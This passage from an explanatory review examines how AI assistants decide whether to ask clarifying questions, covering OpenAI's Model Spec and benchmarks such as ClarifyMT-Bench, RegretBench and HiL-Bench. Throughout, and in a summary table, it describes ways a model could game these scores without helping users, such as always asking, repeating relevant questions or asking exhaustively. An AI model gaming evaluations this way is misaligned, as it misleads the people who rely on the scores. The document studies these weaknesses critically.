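| p = 0.5, L = 4 | 2.50 | 0.305 | 0.10 |

When one reading is much more likely than the rest, stating the assumption works best overall, even when the stakes are too high for a silent guess. When the readings are about equally likely and a mistake would do little harm, stating an assumption and asking a question work about equally well. Asking is clearly best only when the system is very unsure and the stakes are high.

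These results depend heavily on users noticing the mismatch. Stating the assumption would beat asking in all four rows if users always noticed, but it would be little better than a silent guess if they seldom read the qualifying phrase. Users also need the chance to correct the assumption before the assistant acts on it. "I've ordered the 1982 film" states an assumption, but only after the order has been placed.

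Listing every interpretation doesn't depend on the user spotting a mistake. If reading each name carries a penalty of 0.01, the three actresses add up to 0.03, which is less than the penalty for a question, and the list keeps that advantage until it reaches about ten names. When each answer is long, asking becomes the better choice with far fewer interpretations. Three cast lists are tolerable, but three tax calculations would waste more of the user's time than asking "Which year?"

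A list is only as good as the system's knowledge of the readings, which gives larger models an advantage. On 1,000 AmbigQA questions, Tang and colleagues compared a single request for all plausible answers with the full CircleClar procedure, scoring both against the answers each model could reliably give. With Qwen3-30B, a mid-sized open model, the single request scored 24.5 and CircleClar scored 46.3. With GPT-5.5 the scores were 46.9 and 49.3, so the extra checking added little. But GPT-5.5's single list matched the reference set exactly for only 17% of the questions. Some of those mismatches reflect errors in AmbigQA's own lists, which Tang and colleagues found incomplete or unreliable in places.

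Horvitz suggests another option, doing less but doing it correctly. If LookOut couldn't work out the day of a meeting from an email, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the user to choose. Similarly, a research assistant asked for a company's "recent" profits could give the last few years in a short table. The answer is less precise than the user wanted, but it is correct on any likely reading and doesn't require another turn.

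### What OpenAI's Model Spec says

Companies that build chatbots also have to decide how readily their models should ask. OpenAI publishes how it intends its models to behave in the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The first version, released in May 2024, included the default "Ask clarifying questions when necessary", according to the blogger thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. By the second major version, this had become "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate", as thezvi records in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. The new wording puts the option that takes less effort first, in line with most of the table above.

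When one wrong assumption would do far more harm than another, the safest assumption may not be the most likely one. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 edition) gives an example in which a user on a video call points to a chainsaw and asks how to use it. The recommended reply says that the assistant will assume, to be safe, that the user is new to chainsaws, and suggests professional guidance without asking about the user's experience. If the assumption is wrong, an experienced user gets some unneeded advice, whereas the opposite mistake could injure a beginner.

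The same edition treats needless interruption as a fault. In another video example, a user walks away from food cooking on a lit stove. The assistant should speak up only when dark smoke appears, and an earlier warning about the unattended pan counts as a violation. This is close to Horvitz's lower threshold, below which software should leave the user alone.

OpenAI says the assistant should never ask about a user's intent in order to decide whether to refuse. If the intent is unclear and there is no other reason to refuse, the assistant should typically assume good intentions and help. For example, it should answer "What is the volume of a spherical bomb with radius 1 meter?" with the formula for the volume of a sphere and a note about safety. Asking whether the user intends to build the bomb is a violation. The decision rule suggests a reason, though OpenAI doesn't put it this way. Anyone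 planning to build a bomb can say no, so the reply would hardly improve the system's judgement, and everyone with an innocent reason for asking would have to answer an accusation.

OpenAI has since revised the document. In December 2025, for example, it added principles for users under 18, announced in *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025).

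## How do clarification benchmarks score a question?

To score clarifying questions, a benchmark designer has to decide what makes "Which film?" better than "Could you tell me more?" Designers have compared a model's question with stored ones, labelled when a model should ask, had a second model rate the question, and built simulated users to answer it. A model can score well under each of these methods while being little help to a person, and working out how is a good way to find out what the method measures.

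### Matching the question to a stored one

The oldest of these rules comes from research on search engines. Qulac (2019) and ClariQ (2020), both by Mohammad Aliannejadi and colleagues, dealt with short, ambiguous search queries. According to Ta and colleagues, a system had to choose, rank or write a good clarifying question at a single point in a conversation.

Suppose the stored questions for "Who played Annie?" are "Which film do you mean?" and "Do you mean a film or a stage production?" A system that ranks either one first scores well, and a system that ranks "Do you like musicals?" first scores badly. This test is easy to run and repeat because nobody has to answer the question. But "Did you see it on television?" might get no credit, although it would help a user who had forgotten the year. Ranking tasks also treat every request as needing a question, so they can't detect a system that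 asks about clear requests.

QuestBench avoids the problem of good questions that the benchmark hasn't stored, because the model chooses from a fixed list. *When and What to Ask* (Zhao, Fang and Cheng, 2026) describes it as a set of reasoning problems that each lack exactly one fact, with multiple-choice options from which the model picks the question that would supply it. If a problem says that Ann has three more apples than Bob and asks how many Ann has, the right question is clearly how many Bob has. However, the format reveals that something is missing, which is often the hardest thing to notice in a real request. A model can also improve its odds by ruling out options that ask for numbers already in the problem.

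Newer benchmarks still use stored questions, and a language model decides what counts as a match. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4.1 to rate questions from 0 to 5 by how closely they matched a stored one. Human raters using the same scale broadly agreed with it (the correlation was 0.66, where 1 would mean that the two sets of ratings rose and fell exactly together). The instructions deduct points for leaving out key information but not for asking for too much. In one example, a user wants help planning a three-day trip, and the stored question covers the destination, dates, budget and activities. A model that asked only "Where to?" would probably lose points, so the safest way to score well is to ask every user for all the details at once.

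### Labelling each turn "ask" or "answer"

The main score in ClarifyMT-Bench depends only on whether the model asks a question, not on how it words it. Luo and colleagues started with 1,020 ambiguous requests, most of them written by language models. They continued each one in six ways, varying how the user replies to a first clarifying question, and labeled every turn "ask" or "answer". A model's score is the share of turns on which its choice matches the label.

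The table shows the replies for the trip example and how two models scored on the next turn. The last column, calculated from the labels, is for a hypothetical model that always asks a clarifying question.

| The user's reply | Label | Llama 3.1 70B | o3 | Always asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise: Kyoto, with dates and a budget | Answer | 70.4% | 55.9% | 0% |
| Vague: somewhere in Japan in early spring | Ask | 85.1% | 73.3% | 100% |
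| Off topic: is Japan safe? | Ask | 90.9% | 76.8% | 100% |
| Contradictory: keep it cheap, no, make it fancy | Ask | 88.7% | 68.1% | 100% |
| Factually wrong: Kyoto, near the Eiffel Tower | Ask | 88.7% | 54.7% | 100% |
| Refusal: anything is fine, just plan it | Answer | 39.0% | 56.5% | 0% |
| Average | | 77.1% | 64.2% | 66.7% |

Llama 3.1 70B had the highest average of the ten models tested, but it scored only about ten points higher than an imaginary model that always asks a question. OpenAI's o3 scored lower than that model. The score doesn't depend on what the question is about, so the imaginary model could ask every user for their favourite colour and get the same score.

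Some of the labels are debatable. A travel agent who heard "somewhere in Japan in early spring" might well sketch three days in Kyoto and invite corrections. A model tested on ClarifyMT-Bench can't give an answer with a stated assumption and a question attached, because the prompt requires every reply to open with either "The answer is" or "The clarifying question is". The prompt also includes a reminder that the model can ask, which real users seldom give.

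Luo and colleagues conclude that models get worse as a conversation goes on, but their turn-by-turn figures seem to be cumulative. Llama 3.1 8B chose correctly on 53.4% of first turns and 71.2% of second turns taken alone. Its reported second-turn score is 38.0%, the product of the two. If a conversation counts as correct at the second turn only when the model also got the first one right, scores will usually fall even if the second turn is no harder.

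Using two rates instead of one average exposes a model that always asks. IN3 is a set of instructions for AI agents, some vague and some clear. Zhao, Fang and Cheng used it to test their own models. They report the share of vague tasks on which a model asks at least one question and the share of clear tasks on which it responds directly. A model that always asks gets 100% and 0%. One that asks at random on 30% of tasks gets 30% and 70%, and the two figures add up to 100% at any other random rate too. Only a model that can tell vague tasks from clear ones gets a higher total. The first rate still counts any question, so a model gets credit for asking "Would you like that as a table?" even if the missing detail is the address.

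### Having a model rate the question

A judge model, which reads and scores the conversation, can assess a question's content without a list of approved wordings. In *A Tri-Agent Framework for Evaluating and Aligning Question Clarification Capabilities*, Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2025) used one copy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to ask the questions, another to play the user and a third to judge.

One evaluation used 200 conversations about supply chains. A simulated user might begin with "What is the forecast?" when the hidden request was for next month's sales forecast for a particular product at a particular warehouse. The questioner had to find the missing details and then write out the complete request. A judge compared that version with the hidden one and rated the conversation on several scales from 1 to 5. The average scores were 4.48 for the relevance of the questions, 4.25 for their clarity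 and 4.15 for how completely they covered the missing details. The judge marked the final request as correct in 87% of the conversations.

The judge had access to the hidden request, so it could catch mistakes that sound harmless. In one kind of failure, the questioner asked which month the user meant, got the answer "the upcoming summer month", and continued without finding out whether that was June, July or August.

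There is little evidence that the judge's ratings are sound. One of the three researchers rated 50 of the conversations for completeness, and those ratings had a correlation of 0.87 with the judge's. Nobody checked the judge's ratings for relevance or clarity. A high correlation also wouldn't reveal whether the judge rated every conversation a point too high, and a judge may overrate questions that it would have written itself, as it would have here. Zhao, Pandey and Misra call the check preliminary and recommend a larger one with several raters.

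A model could get good marks by being polite and exhaustive. The judge takes off a point for each detail the questioner fails to pursue, while the number of turns (4.83 on average) is reported separately and doesn't lower any rating. Nearly all the opening requests called for a question or a confirmation, so a model that always asked would also look excellent at detecting ambiguity. Ta and colleagues decided against a judge for their main score because a question can sound natural and helpful without separating the possible readings. For example, "I'd love to help! Could you tell me a little about the production you have in mind?" is friendlier than "Which year?" but less useful.

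### Answering the question and grading the result

If a simulated user answers the model's clarifying questions, the designer can check whether the model's final answer is right without having to define a good question. *InteractComp* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) does this with 210 questions for models that search the web. Each question describes only what an obscure target and a famous lookalike have in common. For example, the target could be the 1999 film *Annie* and the lookalike the 1982 version. The question would mention the orphan and the billionaire, and the simulated user would hold back the fact that the 1999 film was made for television. In each of up to ten rounds, the model can search, ask the user a question or give its answer. The user can reply only "yes", "no" or "I don't know".

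GPT-5 had the highest score of the 17 models, 13.7%, when it had to ask for the hidden details, and it scored 67.9% when given them at the start. The 71.5% that Deng and colleagues quote beside the 13.7% belongs to o3, which scored 10.0% when it had to ask. Restricting users to yes-or-no answers explains less than half of the gap, since GPT-5 reached only 25.7% when they could reply freely.

Final accuracy doesn't show why a model failed. GPT-4o-mini spent 74% of its rounds asking questions and GLM-4.5 spent 0.25%, yet both got about 7% of the answers right. Deng and colleagues therefore sorted the failed conversations of three models by cause. In 70.5% of GPT-5's failures, the model had answered after asking little or nothing. In 87.8% of Claude Sonnet 4's, it had asked and searched but still settled on the wrong candidate. Requiring eight questions before an answer raised GPT-5's accuracy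 from 20% to 40% but improved Claude Sonnet 4's only modestly. On FinInteract, however, Wang and colleagues found that compulsory questions made GPT-5 much worse.

InteractComp doesn't penalize questions, so a model loses nothing by asking them until its rounds run out. The answer is always the less famous of two similar things, so a model trained on enough of these items might also learn to think of the obvious candidate and then name a less famous thing like it. Deng and colleagues revised any question that at least two of three strong models could answer without asking anything. That rules out easy guesses by models that don't know the pattern, but a model could still learn it.

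### RegretBench: charging for the conversation

RegretBench, by Ta and colleagues, scores the whole conversation, including the effort needed to reach the answer. Its 6,664 requests come from two collections of ambiguous factual questions and one of product searches. Each request has a list of possible intents and the variables that separate them, such as year, country or occupation.

The model can word its questions however it likes. A program maps each question to the closest variable, so "Which year?" and "When did it come out?" would both count as asking about the year. A question that fits none of the variables is "unsupported", and the program treats it as having revealed nothing. Otherwise, GPT-5 Nano simulates the user and replies in line with the hidden intent. The model can ask questions for up to five turns before it has to answer.

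The reward for a conversation is

R = U − C − P

U is 1 if the model ends up with the right intent and 0 otherwise. C is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) the model wrote, multiplied by a fixed weight. P is the sum of penalties for unsupported questions, for questions asked after the intent was already clear, for failing to answer before the turns run out, and for user replies that are uncertain, contradictory or off topic.

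Ta and colleagues then compare the model with a reference planner, a program that works directly with the stored intents and variables. Regret is the planner's reward minus the model's. Suppose, with invented figures, that the planner scores 0.95 on "Who played Annie?", and that a model finds the right film but is penalised 0.25 for wordiness and a useless question. The model's reward is 0.75 and its regret is 0.20. Because questions help more with some requests than others, the researchers divide regret by the planner's advantage over an immediate guess. Guessing among three equally likely films gives an average reward of 0.33, so the planner's advantage is 0.62 and the model's normalised regret is 0.32. A normalised regret of 0 means the model matched the planner, 1 means it did no better than an immediate guess, and anything above 1 means it did worse.

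| On factual questions | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-4.1 | K2-Think V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.839 | 0.793 | 0.745 |
| Questioning turns | 1.38 | 1.20 | 4.08 |
| Token cost | 0.140 | 0.113 | 4.584 |
| Penalties | 0.041 | 0.021 | 0.476 |
| Reward | 0.659 | 0.658 | −4.24 |
| Normalised regret | 0.56 | 0.58 | 8.75 |

K2-Think V2 has a slightly lower success rate than the other two models, but its reward is so far below zero that a model that produced no output would have scored higher. (Subtracting its cost and penalties from its success rate gives −4.32, not the published −4.24, but the difference doesn't affect the comparison.) GPT-4.1 is a much older model than Gemini 3.1 Pro and identified the intent less often, but it earned nearly the same reward because it wrote less.

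K2-Think V2's four questioning turns account for only a small part of its penalty. It used about three times as many questioning turns as Gemini 3.1 Pro, but 33 times as many tokens. K2-Think V2 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it replies. If the token count includes that reasoning, most of the penalty is for text that no user would have had to read.

The planner is also an unfair standard. For 15 of the 16 models and settings in the main comparison, reward and regret add up to between 0.995 and 0.998, so the planner must be earning almost the maximum reward and losing almost none of it for asking questions. Every model lost at least about 0.10 for its words. Part of each model's regret therefore comes from writing in sentences, and even a perfect model would have some.

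### RegretBench's assumptions

Ta and colleagues pick the hidden intent from the list with equal probability, which makes guessing look worse than it usually is. Dividing regret by normalised regret suggests that an immediate guess was worth roughly 0.4 on these questions. One model, K2-V2, almost never asked anything and found the right intent 39% of the time.

Real users rarely divide evenly among the possible meanings. Suppose that 70% of the people who ask "Who played Annie?" mean the 1982 film, that asking a clarifying question raises the chance of a right answer to 0.95, and that we subtract 0.3 for the nuisance of answering it. Asking then scores 0.65, which is better than guessing at random among three films (0.33) but worse than guessing the 1982 film (0.70). Ta and colleagues reduced this problem by removing requests with one overwhelmingly likely meaning, such as what Neymar is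 known for, and keeping those like "Where is Fort Amsterdam located?", where several places share the name. Without data on what people meant, treating the meanings as equally likely is a reasonable default. But the filter also removed the requests that a good assistant should answer without asking, so RegretBench can't penalise a model for questioning users who were clear the first time.

RegretBench penalizes the assistant's tokens but not the user's effort. It would therefore penalize "Do you mean the 1982, 1999 or 2014 film?" more than "Which film?", even though the longer question is easier to answer, especially for someone who has forgotten the year. In the conversations Dingemanse and colleagues studied, people tended to choose the longer kind.

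A wrong answer scores 0, the same as no answer, so the loss L in the earlier decision rule is always zero. This scoring suits a question asked out of idle curiosity better than one whose answer will be engraved on a trophy. Ta and colleagues acknowledge that extra confirmation may be worthwhile when the stakes are high.

They also tested two models with less helpful users. With cooperative users, Qwen 3.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick earned almost the same reward, 0.566 and 0.565. With vague users they earned 0.433 and 0.529, and with contradictory users 0.400 and 0.490. Qwen's success rate fell only from 71% to 67% between the cooperative and the contradictory users, but its questioning turns rose from 1.07 to 2.33. More than half of its lost reward came from the extra words, and another fifth came from penalties. Some of those penalties may reflect the user's behaviour more than the model's,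 because a good question incurs one if the user wanders off topic.

In product searches, where a request might fit several items in a shop, none of the three models tested did much better than guessing. Llama 4 Maverick again had the best normalised regret, at 0.99, and Grok 4.1 Fast scored 2.01.

A model could do well on RegretBench by starting every conversation with a two-word question about the detail most likely to be unclear, usually a year or a place, and answering on the next turn. This is reasonable when every request is ambiguous, but it would be very annoying in an assistant that people use every day, and the score wouldn't reflect that.

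### Coding tasks with details removed

In programming, a benchmark designer can check the result by running the finished code. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) took 300 tasks from existing benchmarks, half of them repairs to real software and half database queries, and put three to five gaps in each. Some gaps are missing values, such as the definition of "quick" in a request to count "quick pit stops". Others are ambiguous or contradictory instructions. The agent can ask a simulated colleague, a language model that supplies a missing detail if the question addresses a gap and otherwise returns "irrelevant question".

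Many of the gaps become apparent only once the work has begun. In the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of them when it could inspect the database and 11% when it had only the written request. A test that scores only the first reply would miss most of the gaps the model could find.

The table gives the share of tasks that each agent solved in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Database tasks, all details given | Database tasks, agent may ask | Software repairs, all details given | Software repairs, agent may ask |
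|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

These models date from early 2026 and have successors, so the figures may already understate what agents can do. Simple arithmetic accounts for some of the large falls. HiL-Bench excludes any gap that an agent could fill by guessing, so an agent has to find every remaining gap. If it finds each of four gaps with a probability of 0.6, independently, it will find all four on only 13% of attempts, and it has about a 34% chance of doing so at least once in three attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 39.3% on the database tasks, which is close to that 34%. An agent in an ordinary office could often fill a gap with a sensible default, but HiL-Bench gives no credit for recognizing when a default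 is good enough.

Trinh and colleagues score the questions themselves with a measure called Ask-F1, which uses the same formula as AmbigQA's F1 score. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that are relevant to a gap, and recall is the share of gaps that its questions resolve. An agent that asks 50 questions and resolves four of five gaps has a recall of 80%, but if only four of its questions are relevant, its precision is 8% and its score is 14.5%. The measure therefore works well against flooding the user with questions. However, it counts every relevant question, including repeats, so an agent can raise its score by repeating itself. An agent that asks ten questions, two of them relevant, and resolves two of four gaps scores 29%. If it then asks each relevant question five more times, its precision rises from 20% to 60% and its score to 55%, although it has resolved no more gaps.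 The reward that Trinh and colleagues use for training does penalise repeats, so the fix should be easy.

They also describe Ask-F1 and the final result as tightly linked. Their figures for the software repairs don't clearly show this, since Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest Ask-F1 of the four models (29.9%) but solved the most tasks.

Other coding benchmarks grade only the finished work. In *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (King and Flanigan, 2026), the agent starts with a user's opening message instead of the full bug report. It can message a simulated user who knows the whole report, and tests then check whether its fix works. This is close to how people use such agents, but a failed test doesn't show whether the agent asked the wrong question or asked the right one and then wrote bad code. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) raises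 this objection to grading only the final result in general, and assesses the questions, the plan and the code separately.

The instructions given to the agent also affect the score. Pu and colleagues tell their agents that the task "may be missing critical information" and that they can ask the user about it. The agent still has to find what is missing, but few real users would think to give it this warning.

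### What each design can detect

The table compares the designs. RegretBench and HiL-Bench have their own rows because they add penalties or measures that a check of the final answer lacks.

| Design | Can detect | Cannot detect | How to raise the score without helping the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with a stored question (ClariQ, QuestBench) | Questions that miss the known gap | Useful questions that nobody stored, or questions about requests that were already clear | Imitate the usual questions, or ask about everything at once |
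| "Ask" or "answer" labels (ClarifyMT-Bench, IN3) | Answering too soon or asking too long | Whether the question was any good | Ask anything at all whenever a request looks vague |
| Ratings by a judge model (the three-role test with Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | Irrelevant, unclear or missing questions | Faults that the judge shares with the tested model | Be polite and exhaustive |
| Simulated user, final answer graded (InteractComp, *Dialogue SWE-Bench*) | Whether the conversation led to the right result | Wasted questions, or which step went wrong | Keep asking until the turns run out |
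| Simulated user, with costs and penalties (RegretBench) | Wordiness, repeated questions and failure to stop | The user's effort, the harm of a wrong answer, or questions about clear requests | Open every conversation with a two-word question |
| Simulated user, with gaps counted (HiL-Bench) | Which gaps the agent found, and whether its code then worked | Whether a sensible default would have been enough | Repeat questions already known to be relevant |

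## Do language models ask when they should, and what does training do to the habit?

Most clarification benchmarks give the model a strong hint to ask, either by telling it that it can or by including only requests that need a question. A chatbot in ordinary use gets no such hint, so whether it asks depends largely on its training. Researchers who leave out the hint find that models rarely ask. But people don't ask often either, so it matters more whether models ask at the right moments.

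### Model replies inside human conversations

In *Grounding Gaps*, Shaikh and colleagues compared what a person and a model said next in the same conversation. They took 100 conversations from each of three collections: emotional support, English lessons, and attempts to persuade someone to donate money. Each time the supporter, teacher or persuader was about to speak, GPT-3.5 received the conversation so far and wrote its own version of the message. GPT-4 then labelled both the human and the generated messages.

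On average, the generated messages were 77.5% less likely to contain a grounding act, which here meant a clarifying question, a follow-up question or an acknowledgement. The table shows the share of messages containing each type of act.

| Type of message | Supporters | GPT-3.5 as supporter | Teachers | GPT-3.5 as teacher | Persuaders | GPT-3.5 as persuader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifying question | 3.1% | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
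| Follow-up question | 27.9% | 10.8% | 12.0% | 11.6% | 8.2% | 1.7% |
| Acknowledgement | 12.9% | 1.1% | 16.6% | 5.7% | 6.1% | 1.8% |

The 77.5% averages the drops for all three acts, so it is a poor guide to clarifying questions alone. A message counted as an acknowledgement only if it did nothing else, which lowers the count for a chatbot that always writes full replies. In the English lessons, GPT-3.5 asked about as many follow-up questions as the teachers. The gap in clarifying questions is large in relative terms, but even the teachers asked one in only about 4% of their messages.

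A model could match the teachers' 4% and still ask in all the wrong places. To measure placement, Shaikh and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which corrects the agreement between two raters for the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a teacher and a model each ask a clarifying question on 4 turns out of 100. If they never ask on the same turn, they still agree on 92% of turns, because neither asks on those turns. The agreement expected by chance is 92.3%, so κ is about −0.04. If they ask on the same turn twice, κ is 0.48.

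GPT-3.5's κ for clarifying questions was zero or very close to it in all three settings. When the researchers compared people with each other on the emotional-support conversations, κ was 0.48, the same as in the example with two shared questions out of four. A human transcript is therefore only a rough guide to where a question belongs, but GPT-3.5 matched it about as often as chance would predict.

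### What preference training changed

Shaikh and colleagues then trained an open model, Mistral 7B, in the two stages chatbot developers commonly use, and tested ten saved versions from each stage on the emotional-support conversations. In the first stage, the model learned to imitate example replies, which made no clear difference to its agreement with human supporters. In the second, called preference training, it learned from pairs of replies in which one was marked as better. The longer this stage went on, the less the model agreed with the supporters about when to clarify (a correlation of −0.78, where −1 would be a perfectly steady decline). Agreement also fell for follow-up questions (−0.70) and acknowledgements (−0.89).

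One possible reason lies in the preference data, where questions appeared in 13.77% of the preferred replies and 18.35% of the rejected ones. Training on these pairs mildly discourages a model from asking. However, the count includes every question, even "Would you like more tips?", and the rejected replies may have lost for other reasons.

During preference training, Mistral's clarifying questions became slightly more frequent, rising from 0.47% to 0.93% of messages, while κ for these questions fell from 0.12 to 0.10. Both changes are based on very few cases. The conversations contained at most about 1,100 supporter messages, so the number of clarifying questions rose from roughly five to ten, and the margins of error overlap heavily. The trend across ten versions is better evidence than the two end points, though it comes from a single training run.

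Results from another family of models, based on Llama 7B and trained on human preferences, fit the simpler account better. Grounding acts became 7% or 12% less frequent, depending on the training method, and κ fell by about 40%.

Instructions can raise the number of questions without any training. When Shaikh and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to clarify when necessary, ask follow-up questions and show empathy, its clarifying questions rose from none to 1.2% of messages, but κ for them was slightly below zero. Follow-up questions rose from 10.8% to 42.3%, well above the human supporters' 27.9%. They call the improvement in agreement minimal, which is right for clarifying questions but seems too harsh for follow-up questions, where κ rose from 0.12 to 0.26.

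### Questions in chat logs

*Navigating Rifts*, by Shaikh and colleagues, studies real chatbot conversations from the public WildChat collection and logs from Microsoft's Bing Chat. Users clarified in 6% of their turns and assistants in 2%. The chatbots' low rate alone doesn't show that they ask too little, because human assistants also clarified in 2% of their turns in MultiWOZ, a collection in which people play the assistant. The paper's "clarification" label also covers statements that prevent a misunderstanding, so not all of the users' 6% were questions.

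Repairs and rewordings made up about 23% of users' turns with chatbots, compared with 7% with human assistants. The researchers warn that the tasks differed, so the chatbots may not be responsible for the whole difference. Chatbots also gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for human assistants. Some of these long replies may have served as lists of possible readings, letting the user find the right one instead of answering a question.

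Failures also tended to follow earlier failures. In WildChat, 12% of user turns at the start of a conversation were attempts to fix a failure, compared with 30% when the previous user turn had also been one. Shaikh and colleagues conclude that early failures lead to later ones, and a question at the start might prevent some of them. But a hard request could also cause failures throughout a conversation, whatever the assistant did first.

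### RIFTS

The same researchers built RIFTS, a benchmark of 1,740 opening messages from WildChat. Each message has a label for the best kind of first reply: a clarifying question, a follow-up question or neither. "What causes tailbone pain?" supposedly needs a clarifying question, while a request to convert one programming data type into another needs neither.

The seven models tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 23% accuracy, compared with 33% for choosing among the three labels at random. They correctly labeled 96% of the messages that needed no question, but only 2% of the rest. About a quarter of the messages need no question, so a model that never asked anything would score about 25%. The models' average is what we would expect from systems that almost always answer, and it doesn't mean that they judged each message worse than chance.

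The labels are also doubtful. They come from a forecaster, a small language model trained to predict from a user's message alone what that user will do next. If it predicts that the user will repair or clarify something, the message is labeled as one where the assistant should have clarified first. The forecaster had a 61% chance of ranking a message that led to a given reaction above one that didn't (an ROC AUC of 0.61), compared with 50% for guessing.

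Shaikh and colleagues reduced the problem by keeping only messages where the forecast matched what the user did, then choosing those with the most confident forecasts. This ties the labels to real behaviour, but a user who had to correct an answer might not have preferred a question. One message labelled as needing clarification asks for a prediction of a football match between Blackburn Rovers and West Bromwich Albion. A model without current information would struggle with that however many questions it asked. Another asks what causes tailbone pain, and plenty of people who ask that would be happy with a list of common causes.

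RIFTS grades only the first reply, so it can't measure whether a question would have helped. A model gets credit for any clarifying question, even a useless one. In one experiment, the researchers used a forecaster to decide when to tell Llama 3.1 8B to ask, and the model's score rose to 54%. They trained this forecaster and the one used to produce the test labels on different data, but for the same task and with the same method. The improvement therefore partly reflects agreement between two similar forecasters, and the experiment did not measure whether users would have been better off.

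### Recognising ambiguity without asking about it

A model might not ask a clarifying question because it doesn't detect that a request is ambiguous, or because it detects the ambiguity and answers anyway. Su and Cardie tried to separate these causes using 575 ambiguous and 425 clear questions from AmbigQA. Ten models first answered the questions, and GPT-5-nano checked each reply for a clarifying question. In a separate task, the same models received a definition of ambiguity and judged whether each question was ambiguous.

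The table shows six of the models, working without any supporting documents.

| Model | Called ambiguous: ambiguous questions | Called ambiguous: clear questions | Asked about: ambiguous questions | Asked about: clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
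| Claude Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% | 2.8% |

No model asked about more than 4.9% of the ambiguous questions. Su and Cardie describe the pattern as "knowing but not showing", but the first two columns suggest that the models were poor at telling ambiguous questions from clear ones. Qwen2.5-14B called clear questions ambiguous almost as often as ambiguous ones. If the two kinds of question count equally, the ten models were right about 56% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance. Some of the apparent false alarms may be correct, since AmbigQA's annotators missed some readings. Still, if GPT-4o asked about every question it called ambiguous, it would ask about most of the clear ones too.

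Claude Haiku asked for clarification most often, but slightly more often on clear questions than on ambiguous ones. Claude Sonnet asked less than half as often as Haiku on ambiguous questions and almost never on clear ones, so its requests were much better targeted. Adding supporting documents reduced the rate of asking for nearly every model that asked at all. Claude Haiku's rate on ambiguous questions fell from 4.9% to 2.4%.

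The wording of the tasks accounts for an unknown part of the gap. The first task told models to answer the question directly, and the second told them to look for ambiguity. A person given the same instructions would probably also answer in the first task and mention several readings in the second. Su and Cardie blame training that rewards answers human raters find useful, an incentive much like one-shot scoring, which gives no credit for asking a question. They didn't train any models, so their experiment can't test that explanation.

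### Models released in 2026

Su and Cardie published their results in May 2026, but the models they tested were already old. The paper's main tables list Claude 3.5, while its last table gives file names for Claude 4.5, both released before 2026. The models in *Grounding Gaps* and *Navigating Rifts* are even older.

RegretBench and HiL-Bench include models from 2026, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. But because every request in them needs clarification, they don't measure how often these models would ask about clear and unclear requests in an ordinary chat. OpenAI's Model Spec describes when the company wants its models to ask, but doesn't measure how often they do. The low rates in the older studies may not hold for current models, because developers may have changed their training since.

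### Judging a question by what happens next

Zhang, Knox and Choi suspect that the usual way of collecting preferences discourages models from asking clarifying questions (*Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, 2024). Raters rank several candidate replies to a conversation without seeing how it would continue after each one. When asked "Who is the highest paid football player?", GPT-4 named two soccer players and Gemini named an American football quarterback. Either answer looks more complete than "Which kind of football?", even to a rater who sees that the question has two meanings.

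They instead let the conversation run for another turn before ranking the replies. For each question in the training data, they create one simulated user for every accepted answer. If the candidate reply is a clarifying question, each user answers it and the model tries to give that user the right answer. The candidate's score is the share of users who end up with the answer they expected. A direct answer's score is the share of users whose expected answer it matches, and the direct answer wins any tie.

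If three simulated users ask "Who played Annie?", each meaning a different film, answering "Aileen Quinn" satisfies one of them. A model that knows all three casts can satisfy everyone by asking "Which film?", so asking is labelled the better response. A model that knows only the 2014 cast satisfies one user whether it asks or answers "Quvenzhané Wallis", and the tie goes to the direct answer. The label therefore depends on the request's ambiguity and also, as in Tang and colleagues' policy, on what the model can do with the user's reply.

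The researchers trained three small open models and tested them on AmbigQA. The scores below combine precision and recall over the answers that all the simulated users received.

| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers at once | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, no preference training | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, labels based on one reply | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
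| Always asks, labels based on the next turn | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, labels based on the next turn | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Labels based on the next turn produced better questions than labels based on a single reply, by about four to six points. This comparison can't show whether models got better at deciding when to ask, because all of the models in it ask every time.

Part of the measured benefit of asking is also suspect. On clear questions, Llama 2 scored 25.4 when it answered at once and 38.3 when it was trained on the new labels and always asked first. A question about a clear request shouldn't help that much. Zhang and colleagues say questions can help models find correct answers even when nothing is ambiguous. But GPT-4, which played the user, had seen the expected answer. The researchers discarded any reply that contained it, but a reply can give a strong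 clue without stating the answer. A real user who asks who played Annie doesn't know the answer, so they couldn't give such a clue.

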